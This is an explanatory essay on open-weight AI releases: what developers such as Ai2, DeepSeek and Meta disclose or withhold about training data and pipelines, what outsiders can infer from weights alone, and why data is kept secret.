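# Selective disclosure in open-weight AI releases: what it reveals and hides

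## What a model release contains and what open-weight releases leave out

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its abilities depend mostly on its weights, the numbers it learns during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Someone with the weights and the architecture (the plan of the calculations that use the weights) can run the model on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

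Open weights let users run a model privately, choose among companies that host it, or fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source software, lists these advantages in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). But weights are the last product of a long process, and developers who publish them often say little about the rest of it. Selective disclosure means publishing some parts of how a model was made while withholding others. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares the result to a cake without its recipe, because users can add icing but can't change the ingredients. Without the training data, a developer who suspects that Reddit posts make a model less safe can't remove them and retrain it, and a scientist can't check whether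 the data included the answers to a test.

### From raw text to a running service

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle, has documented its Olmo 3 family of models unusually fully. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of the work and lists what Ai2 released from it, so the family is a convenient example to follow from start to finish.

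Ai2 first gathered crawled web text, academic PDFs and other documents, then removed duplicates and filtered what remained. The cleaned pool came to 9 trillion tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Ai2 drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from this pool, repeating some documents and leaving others out. A developer can publish the pool, the mix or both, along with the code that turned one into the other. When a developer names its data sources, it matters whether it is describing the pool or the mix, because only the mix shows which documents the model was trained on and how often.

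In pre-training, by far the longest stage, the model predicts each next token in the mix, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after every batch of predictions. Olmo 3 processed up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. The developer chooses many settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of the adjustments and of the batches, and occasionally saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Ai2 released its intermediate checkpoints together with the training code and logs, and outsiders have used such material. The Open Source Initiative describes a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot it.

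A shorter run called mid-training follows, using text the developer selects to strengthen particular skills. Ai2 used 100 billion tokens, emphasizing mathematics, code and general knowledge, and mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. It then trained Olmo 3 on another 50 to 100 billion tokens, including text from long scientific PDFs, so that the model could handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives but has had little training in answering requests.

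Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, often from a program that checks the result. Ai2 made three variants of Olmo 3 from the same base and released the training data for all of them. One reasons at length before answering, one answers directly, and one is for research on reinforcement learning. Other developers release less. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B performs about as well as the Olmo 3 reasoning model, but Alibaba has not released its base model, so outsiders cannot compare the model before and after post-training.

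Developers test candidate models throughout development, and a release can also include the test questions, prompts and scoring code. Ai2 published its test suite and a tool for keeping test questions out of the training data.

The last component is the serving stack, the software and hardware that load the weights, process many users' requests at once and return the answers. A commercial service usually adds instructions, filters and monitoring. Open-weight releases normally include enough code to run the model, but the developer's own service may use a quite different set-up.

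Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which have both a total and an active parameter count. Some of their layers hold many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The active parameters are the weights used to process a given token. Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks as the leading American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion (5%) are active. Running it requires enough memory for all the parameters, while the computation per token depends on the active ones. Developers can disclose these models as fully as any other. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, accompanies a release with data mixtures, settings, code and checkpoints from every major training stage.

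### Levels of openness

Releases differ in which of these products they include. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) sorts them by whether their weights, data and pipeline are open. Weights are open if anyone can download them. Data are open if the developer publishes all or a large part of the training data from every stage. A list of web addresses also counts if it is exact enough for others to rebuild most of the collection. The pipeline is everything else needed to understand how the developer built the model, including at least the documentation and the code for data processing, training, evaluation and serving. It may also include hyperparameters, checkpoints and logs, but there is no consensus on which of these an open pipeline must contain.

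In October 2026 Zingg and colleagues placed well-known models at the following levels.

| Weights | Data and pipeline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Both closed | OpenAI's GPT-5 family |
| Closed | One or both open | No notable example |
| Open | Both closed | DeepSeek V4 |
| Open | Data open, pipeline closed | Zamba2 (Zyphra) |
| Open | Data closed, pipeline open | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open | Both open | OLMo (Ai2) |

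No notable developer opens its data or pipeline while keeping the weights closed. This is not very surprising, since doing so would help competitors build a similar model and give the developer's own users nothing they could run. Most well-known open-weight models, including Llama 4, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3, have the same level of openness as DeepSeek V4. A developer whose pipeline counts as closed may still describe its methods at length in a paper while withholding the code.

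The boundaries between levels of openness are not sharp. Zingg and colleagues put NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 at the most open level, although NVIDIA lacks the right to redistribute some of the training data. In his lecture *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026), one of the builders of OLMo, treats the Nemotron models as the prime example of a release between open weights and open source. The ETH table lists Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, as a closed-data model even though its developer published part of the data. Even a model at the most open level can be partly opaque, because developers often generate some of the training data with another model, which may be closed. These difficulties are a reason to favor the framework in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, which rates the openness of each component on a gradient and does not prescribe one correct level.

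### The Open Source AI Definition and its critics

For ordinary software, "open source" has had a settled meaning since the late 1990s. Anyone can read the source code, change it and pass it on. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a counterpart for AI, the Open Source AI Definition 1.0. It requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without asking permission. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and what the OSI calls data information, which must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

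Data information does not always include the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divide training data into four legal classes. The developer must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. It must say where to get data that others can view on the public web and data that they can obtain or buy. It must describe data that nobody may share, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could assemble a set with the same structure from its own patients. The OSI does not require all the data because the law often permits training on material that the developer may not redistribute. It argues that such a requirement would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

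Critics objected to the Open Source AI Definition at once. Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, Bradley Kühn (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the definition requires too little disclosure of training sets for the public to reproduce the science behind a system. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that the training data are a neural network's source code, since they are how the model "gets programmed", and suggested calling models with private training data "open weights". Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, replied under Schneier's article that the definition does not allow secret data, because developers must release everything they legally can.

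Whether training data resemble source code depends on what someone wants to do with the model. Engineers who adapt a finished model start from its weights and can usually manage without the original data. This fits the conclusion of the OSI's volunteers that the code for training and data processing matters more than the data for modifying a system. But for someone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, a description of the data is a poor substitute for the data themselves.

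*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) states that its model, Soofi S, satisfies the OSI definition. The developers account exactly for every source in the training mixture but cannot redistribute the text of one, a commercially licensed collection called Genios. Outsiders can therefore rebuild about 99 per cent of the mixture. Stricter proposals for a European definition require every training token to be redistributable, so Soofi S would fail them because of the remaining 1 per cent. But the OSI definition doesn't limit the share of training data that can be withheld, so a model trained mainly on private records could also meet it.

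How serious the lack of reproducibility is depends on how the word is defined. In the strictest sense, a second training run would have to produce identical weights. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Masayuki Hatta (2026) writes that the weights depend on the code, data and hyperparameters, but also on the random numbers drawn during training, the versions of the underlying software and the hardware. The top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, a grading scheme for releases, requires all of the framework's 17 components, including raw data, checkpoints and logs. Hatta points out that even this does not guarantee that a rebuilt model will match the original bit for bit.

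*Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on openly built search systems, therefore separates whether the data and code are available from whether they work as advertised. For the second question, it accepts a looser test than identical weights. Kühn's complaint also concerns a looser standard, the public's ability to repeat the work, and missing data are a real obstacle to that. The OSI does not deny this, and its answers state that the definition "doesn't mandate full reproducibility and transparency but enables them". "Enables" is too strong a word for a model with a large share of unshareable data, since an outsider would have to find a substitute for the missing part and could not be sure it was a good one.

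### What one may do and what one may know

A model's licence sets out what people may do with it, not what they can know about how the developer made it. Much confusion about openness comes from treating a licence as a form of disclosure. A release can have permissive terms and disclose little, or disclose a lot under restrictive terms. Google publishes Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that lets anyone modify and sell the model, but Zingg and colleagues list its data and pipeline as closed. StarCoder2, a model for writing code, is at the most open level of the ETH table, but the OSI's volunteers judged that it would probably meet the definition only if its developers changed the legal terms. Some other developers write their own licences, with conditions such as revenue limits.

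Many models are released without a licence. In *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, Gabriel Toscano collected records of about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that nearly 60 per cent of those labelled "open" had none. The figure is rough because his keyword search also caught some models that did not belong. Users can download and examine an unlicensed model but cannot easily tell what else they may do with it.

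### What popular models disclose, and how good they are

In prominent releases, developers most consistently leave out information about data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, none of which came with the data recipe that the OSI's AI definition requires. (The ten points printed beside the comparison come from the OSI's older definition for software.) The sixteen do not represent all releases, since in the report's introduction Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for publishing the weights, data and training code of a national model.

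Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. In 2025, open-weight models without such disclosure also overtook models that meet the OSI definition in downloads for the first time. Part of the fall probably reflects a change in what people download. Before late 2022, most downloads were of small models that classify text and images or make them searchable. Developers of the large text generators that came later have more commercial value to protect.

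Estimates of how much people use open-weight models vary. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens there had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Longpre and colleagues caution that OpenRouter has a limited user base and favours models that software cannot reach through other services, so its rankings probably overstate the open share. In July Mozilla put open models at roughly a third of real-world use. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report for a figure of 20 per cent of tokens. Both put the open share of revenue at only 4 per cent. Mozilla's survey of developers found that 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both.

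The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka takes an open model's benchmark score and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model was released.

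How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection from a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the average lag at four months in May 2026 and the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October. Closed developers may have reached the same scores even earlier with unreleased models.

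## What outsiders can work out from the weights alone

An open-weight release consists mainly of large tables of numbers, with a short configuration file that specifies how software should use them. Even if the developer explains nothing else, outsiders can read the model's design from these files, identify some of its training text, and often tell whether the developer started from someone else's model.

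### Reading the design

The number and shape of the tables show how many layers a model has, how wide they are, how many tokens its vocabulary contains and, in a mixture-of-experts model, how many experts each layer holds. The number format shows the precision of the stored weights, which can be lower than the precision used in training. Some design choices, such as how much of the preceding text a layer can use, don't change the shape of any table. Software reads these from the configuration file or the accompanying code, and a developer can hardly misstate them without making the model run badly.

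Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, shows how much outsiders can work out from the weights. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 52-layer text model with 28 billion parameters, joined to a 2-billion-parameter component that processes images. Raschka points out in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that the model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. The fair comparison is therefore with Alibaba's dense Qwen3.6 27B, not with the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.6 of about the same size.

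Raschka was most struck by how little memory Muse Glimmer needs for attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. For each new token, a layer computes several queries and compares them with the keys it computed for earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more the layer uses the value stored with it. The model keeps these keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Each layer of Muse Glimmer computes 32 queries per token but only 2 keys and 2 values, so 16 queries share each key.

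The size of the cache follows from these numbers. If each key and each value is a list of 128 two-byte numbers, a layer stores 2 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 bytes per token. The 52 layers together store 52 KiB, which matches Raschka's figure. Qwen3.6 27B needs 64 KiB per token and Google's Gemma 4 31B needs 840 KiB. Muse Glimmer saves more memory on long texts because three of every four layers use only the latest 2,048 tokens and can discard the rest. A text of the maximum length, about 131,000 tokens, therefore needs roughly 1.7 GiB instead of 6.5 GiB.

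The files show that Meta used three short-range layers for every long-range one in Muse Glimmer, compared with five in Gemma 4, but not which other ratios Meta tried or why it chose this one. Outsiders know that Muse Glimmer learned from a larger Muse model only because Meta mentioned it in the release announcement.

### Traces of the training text

When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it said little about their training data, describing a text-only dataset of "trillions of tokens" focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. An outside analysis, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), worked out a little more from the models' vocabulary.

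Before training a model, a developer usually builds its vocabulary with an algorithm that turns frequent strings in a sample of text into single tokens. The sample may differ from the training data, so some tokens rarely or never appear in training. These under-trained tokens can make a model behave strangely, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents ways to detect them automatically.

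A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which has a geometric length. In gpt-oss, about 936 of the 201,088 tokens had embeddings with a length of around 2, while those of some common English words exceeded 200. The tokens with short embeddings probably never occurred in training, where a standard technique called weight decay steadily shrinks any weight that nothing else increases. Surprisingly, some Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites had embeddings almost as long as those of the common English words.

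Long embeddings alone don't prove that OpenAI trained on these phrases. The analysis therefore tested five OpenAI models, asking each one four times to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens and name the language. A model receives a token as a number, not as characters, so it can only translate tokens it learned about in training. The models translated some of the phrases every time and others never, and the phrases they translated were very probably in the training text. One of the five models was GPT-5, whose weights are closed. It shares most of its vocabulary with gpt-oss, so the open weights helped an outsider learn about GPT-5's training text too.

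The source of the phrases is less clear. Recognition of a phrase correlated moderately (0.45) with its number of search results on GitHub, the code-sharing site, where some projects contain spam or lists of terms to block. But a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too, so the correlation doesn't show that the phrases came from GitHub.

Longer passages can give stronger evidence of what a model was trained on. Anyone with the weights can feed a model the opening of a text and calculate the probability it assigns to the exact continuation. If the model gives each of the next 50 tokens a probability of 90 per cent, the probability of the whole passage is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5 per cent. At 20 per cent per token, a more ordinary figure for unfamiliar prose, it would be about 1 in 10<sup>35</sup>. If a model can reproduce a distinctive passage, that passage was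 almost certainly in its training data, though perhaps as a quotation on a website rather than in the original book. Failure to reproduce a text is very weak evidence that it was absent, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

Membership inference, which tests whether a particular document was in the training data, relies on much fainter traces. A typical test checks whether the model predicts the document better than similar documents from outside the training data. Such tests remain weak on large models. Olmo 3 processed up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a 700-token news article that appeared once would be about one part in eight billion of that total. Any slight improvement in predicting the article is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between texts, since a formulaic press release is easier to predict than a poem whether or not the model was trained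 on either.

A fair comparison is also hard to find. If the outside documents are more recent, the test may only detect new names and topics. An article missing from the training data may also have near-copies there, so the right answer isn't obvious. These problems don't arise when the developer publishes its data because, as Zingg and colleagues observe, anyone can then search them.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

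A developer can download a model, train it further and release the result under a new name. Outsiders have much better tests for this than for what data a model was trained on. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that training normally begins with random weights. Its null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to reject, is that two models began from independent sets of random weights, so two models can count as independent even if their developers used identical training data.

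Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. Shuffling the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the model's output. So if two models are independent, unit 17 of one should resemble unit 17 of the other no more than it resembles any other unit. If one descends from the other, the units still correspond, because further training alters them without changing their order.

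The simplest version of the test measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures again after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original one, that match at least as well as the original. With 999 shuffles, it can't fall below 1 in 1,000. Zhu and colleagues get far smaller p-values with a shortcut that pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the pairs follow the original order.

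The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. Further training weakened the signal surprisingly little. Llemma, a mathematics model that started from Llama 2, remained easy to recognise after training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Meta had used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

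Someone hiding a copy could defeat this test by shuffling the model's units before releasing it. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that realigns the units first and also works on models with different architectures. It doesn't produce exact p-values, but its results on 141 independent pairs of models were distributed much as p-values should be. For related pairs, the result was close to zero, even after the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch.

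Tests that compare what happens inside two models as they process text are less reliable evidence of copying. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, ran one such test, REEF, on two unrelated models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and got similarity scores above 0.8 for some early layers. Zhang suspects that models trained on trillions of tokens come to represent text in similar ways.

Developers can also use information that outsiders lack. Some plant secret question-and-answer pairs in the training data and later check whether a suspect model gives the right answers. Zhang credits this approach with exposing Llama3-V as a copy of a Chinese MiniCPM model, which could read rare ancient inscriptions. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data instead. Models tend to retain text from later in training slightly better,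 so a copy should do better on documents the original model processed late. This works even when the suspect's weights are closed, but an outsider can't verify the result without the training order. Developers may not want to disclose the order, for fear of copyright claims or of helping competitors. The paper suggests revealing it for only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles.

### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

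In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen's weights were already open, so the charge was that Huawei had hidden the model's origin. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and compared how this spread changes from the first layer to the last. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, though some within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. As further evidence, zhangxinyue (2025) reported that Huawei's published code still contained a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team.

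Huawei's AI lab denied the accusation the next day, saying it had not made Pangu by continuing to train another company's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The company said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked all open-source components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). Its use of open-source components is a reasonable explanation for the copyright notice, since borrowing code is normal and doesn't imply borrowing weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

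The correlation of 0.927 was suggestive but not conclusive, because it rests on a few dozen layers and two unrelated curves of that length can look alike. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested several measures on more than 110 pairs of models. HonestAGI's measure correctly gave high scores to models that share a base, but it often failed to distinguish independent models from models of different sizes in the same series.

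Zhang's test, from August 2025, is much harder to dismiss. Pangu and Qwen have 101,486 tokens in common. Zhang looked for the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings of these tokens onto the other's, and measured how close it comes to a simple reordering of the numbers in each embedding. If an embedding has *n* numbers, the score *c* can be at most *n*. For unrelated models, the probability of scoring *c* or more is at most roughly

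*n*! × exp(−*c*²/2),

where *n*! is the number of possible reorderings. Qwen2.5-14B has embeddings of 5,120 numbers, so this bound falls below 1 once the score passes about 280. The score for Pangu and Qwen was 3,862, which gives a p-value below 10<sup>−3,000,000</sup>.

That number shouldn't be taken literally. Zhang warns that rounding errors could in a bad case halve the score and that the true p-value is much larger. But half of 3,862 is still far above 280. The test doesn't show which model came first, so Zhang relies on the dates, and Pangu appeared about nine months after Qwen. A positive result has one innocent explanation, which is that both models started from the same random weights. In a separate experiment, Zhang found that small models with the same starting weights tested as related even after training on different data, while models with the same data and different starting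 weights did not. It would be a strange coincidence if Huawei and Alibaba had used the same starting weights.

The weights therefore strongly support the accusation, at least on reuse. Some of what Huawei said could still be true, because a company can start from another's weights and still do a huge amount of training on its own chips. In its technical report, Huawei claims to have trained on 13 trillion tokens. If Huawei did start from scratch, its earliest checkpoints and training logs would be the best evidence.

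### Distillation from rivals

A developer can benefit from another company's model without copying its weights. In distillation, it trains its own model on text that the other model produced, which is possible even when that model's weights are closed. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had distilled its Claude models by generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic accepts that distillation is common and legitimate in itself, for example when a company makes a smaller version of its own model.

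Anthropic's figures come from activity on its own service, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to the three companies. Even if those links are correct, outsiders can't tell from the number of exchanges how many ended up in training data or how much they improved the resulting models. At a thousand tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, which is very little for pre-training but could be a lot for post-training, where developers use smaller, carefully chosen datasets.

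DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their main models, but the weights alone are unlikely to show whether a model was distilled from another company's. A distilled model can start from its own random weights and never contain any of the other model's. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a pair as independent, so a negative result on their test does not rule out distillation. An outsider could look for Claude's turns of phrase in a suspect model's output, but the web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, and a developer could have collected it there without opening an account. Better evidence would have to come from the developer's training data, which these companies keep private.

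### What the weights do not record

Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a model's parameters don't link back to its training data, and that researchers need both the parameters and the data to investigate where a piece of knowledge came from. A passage that the model recites can show that a text was in the training data, but not what share of the data was code, books or web pages, or what the developer filtered out.

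The order of training is similarly hard to recover. In gpt-oss, some of the longest embeddings belong to words such as "accordingly" and "code", which are common in reasoning about programs. OpenAI may have finished with reinforcement learning on coding tasks while the embeddings of other words shrank a little, or training may have changed the embeddings of these words more strongly throughout. The analysis of gpt-oss mentions both explanations, and the weights are consistent with either.

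The shortest embeddings in gpt-oss might contain a rough record of how long training lasted. If a token never appears in training, weight decay multiplies its embedding at each step by about 1 − *ηλ*, where *η* is the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and *λ* is the strength of the decay. Someone who knew both settings and the embedding's starting length could estimate the number of steps. But the final weights record neither setting, and estimating computing power would also require knowing how many tokens the model processed in each step. The released weights also contain no trace of failed runs or of the smaller models that a developer trained to compare designs.

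Outsiders depend on what the developer tells them about training, and the weights are of limited use for checking it. Zingg and colleagues point out that even when a developer publishes its data and code, users can't confirm that the weights came from that data and code. Few organisations could afford to repeat the training, and a faithful repeat would still produce different weights.

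## What developers say and withhold about training data

Developers describe their training data in technical reports, in model cards (the short documents that accompany a download) and, since 2025, in summaries that European law requires. DeepSeek, for example, explains the engineering of its V4 models, released in April 2026, at great length but discloses very little about their training data.

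### Two paragraphs on 32 trillion tokens

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) devotes two paragraphs to a pre-training corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. According to the first, DeepSeek built on the corpus of its earlier V3 model and aimed for more variety, higher quality and longer texts. It filtered out web text that software had produced in bulk or from templates, to avoid model collapse, a loss of quality that can occur when models train on the output of other models. Mathematics and code remain core components, and during mid-training DeepSeek added "agentic data", which usually means records of a model using tools to carry out tasks. It also enlarged the multilingual part and emphasized long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. The second paragraph covers processing, including vocabulary size and how DeepSeek packed documents together into training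 sequences.

The two paragraphs don't name any datasets, websites or publishers. They omit the proportions of the categories and languages, the date collection ended, and any licence information, even for the scientific papers. They also omit the share of synthetic text (text written by a model). The filter removed some machine-written pages from the web data, but DeepSeek may have generated other text itself.

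DeepSeek is far more precise about the rest of pre-training. The report gives the smaller model's learning rate for most of the run (2.7 × 10<sup>−4</sup>), the number of warm-up steps (2,000) and the usual batch size (75.5 million tokens). It also describes two techniques that prevented sudden failures during training, although DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why they work.

In its model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) divides the pre-training data into public material from the internet and proprietary datasets licensed from third parties it doesn't name. It warns that both kinds of data may contain personal information that its filters missed. It also says that a small portion of the question-and-answer pairs used in later training may be based on what users typed.

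DeepSeek has been more specific about V3. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes a supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1, a reasoning model built on V3. In the supplement, DeepSeek said it trained V3's base model only on "plain web pages and e-books", without deliberately adding synthetic data, though some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. But V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens, so more than half of V4's corpus must be newer material or repeated text.

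The Stanford researchers gave DeepSeek points for describing how it processed its data and why it generated synthetic examples for R1. They gave it none for identifying its main public datasets, its licensed sources or its web crawler, the program that collects pages. Someone had asked on GitHub for the crawler's name and received no reply. The V4 report also gives some information about methods and almost none about sources.

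### What Meta stopped disclosing

Meta used to disclose much more. *LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) has a table of the model's seven data sources and their shares of the training mix. Two-thirds came from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages, and 4.5 per cent came from books. Some of the books were out of copyright, but others came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles from a pirate library. The description was precise enough for other developers to build RedPajama, an imitation of the whole mix.

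In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta for copyright infringement, and their complaint relied on Meta's own table of training data. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2. The Llama 2 paper disclosed that the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens of "publicly available" data but named none of the sources. It said only that Meta had excluded data from its own products and from some sites with a lot of personal information.

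The lawsuit alone can't explain the change, since Meta had probably written most of the Llama 2 paper before the authors sued. But the legal risk was easy to foresee, and other authors had sued OpenAI in June.

The Llama 3 paper of 2024 is better evidence of Meta's motives. It gives the approximate proportions of the final training mix: 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text. Competitors would value these figures, because finding a good mix takes many expensive experiments. Meta still didn't name its sources, which would have interested copyright owners more. Publishing the mix but withholding the sources looks more like legal caution than commercial secrecy.

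The book authors' lawsuit, *Kadrey v. Meta*, later revealed much of what the papers had omitted. Court records show that Meta considered paying publishers for books, then downloaded them from LibGen, another pirate library, after the question had reached its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. One internal email, which no examination of the weights could have uncovered, listed ways to reduce the legal risk, including not disclosing the use of LibGen.

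Meta nevertheless won the main part of the case. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that training Llama on the books of thirteen authors was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The authors had not produced enough evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. Chhabria stressed that the ruling applied only to these authors and that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He also left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them, as file-sharing software often does.

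A case against Anthropic makes the financial stakes clearer. Another California judge, William Alsup, ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). American law normally allows damages of at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so damages for 482,000 books could range from about $360 million to $72 billion.

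Anthropic's liability came from how it had obtained the books, even though the judge considered the training itself lawful. A list of sources discloses how a developer obtained its data, so a developer that expects to win on fair use can still have a strong reason to keep its sources secret.

### Reasons for withholding data

Copyright is the best-documented reason developers withhold training data, though most of the evidence comes from one company. Zingg and colleagues explain that anyone can search a published dataset for their own work, but it is much harder to prove that a private dataset contains it. They add that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data.

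Secrecy about training data doesn't remove the risk of copyright claims, because a model can reproduce some of its training text. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics a model had memorised and reproduced were infringing copies, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. Open-weight developers are more exposed to such claims in one respect, because anyone can test their models for memorised passages, privately and as often as they like, and the developer can't block the attempts.

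Privacy is a good reason to withhold some text. Publishing a corpus would let anyone search it for personal information, including information that the original website has since deleted. Publishing training examples based on users' conversations would be worse. But privacy doesn't prevent a developer from naming the large websites and datasets it used or giving their proportions.

Contracts with data owners can likewise prevent developers from publishing data without preventing them from describing it. Zingg and colleagues note that owners of proprietary data are unlikely to agree to its publication, which is understandable when they sell access to it. The developers of Soofi S, the German and English model, could not redistribute the Genios collection, but they named it and reported its share of the mix. Some contracts may forbid even that, but a developer can then at least mention the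 restriction. Stanford's index gives a point for information on payments to data owners even if the developer only reports that its contracts prohibit disclosure. DeepSeek did not earn that point.

Competitive motives are harder to assess. Hohensinner and colleagues attribute secrecy about data to economic and proprietary concerns, but only as background, without testing the claim. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) quotes the objection that disclosure under California's law gives others a "roadmap" to how companies like xAI train their models. This argument obviously serves companies that oppose disclosure rules, but it has some basis. Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which high-quality proprietary data improved a model's performance. And a developer that publishes its architecture and training settings, as DeepSeek does, may have little besides its data to distinguish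 it from rivals. DeepSeek's behaviour fits this motive and the legal one about equally well.

Some disclosures would be embarrassing. In another document from the *Kadrey* case, Meta employees worried that press coverage of a pirated dataset could weaken the company's position with regulators. A full corpus might show that a company had trained on a rival's output, on the questions of a test it claimed to do well on, or on material that looks bad. OpenAI probably would not have chosen to publicize the gambling and pornography phrases that outsiders found in the vocabulary of gpt-oss. Companies rarely record embarrassment as a motive, and even in the Meta document it is hard to separate from the legal risk.

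### Partial releases

As a compromise, NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron 3 training data that it has the right to redistribute and withholds the rest. Zingg and colleagues observe that publishing most of the data lets a developer benefit from proprietary material without releasing it.

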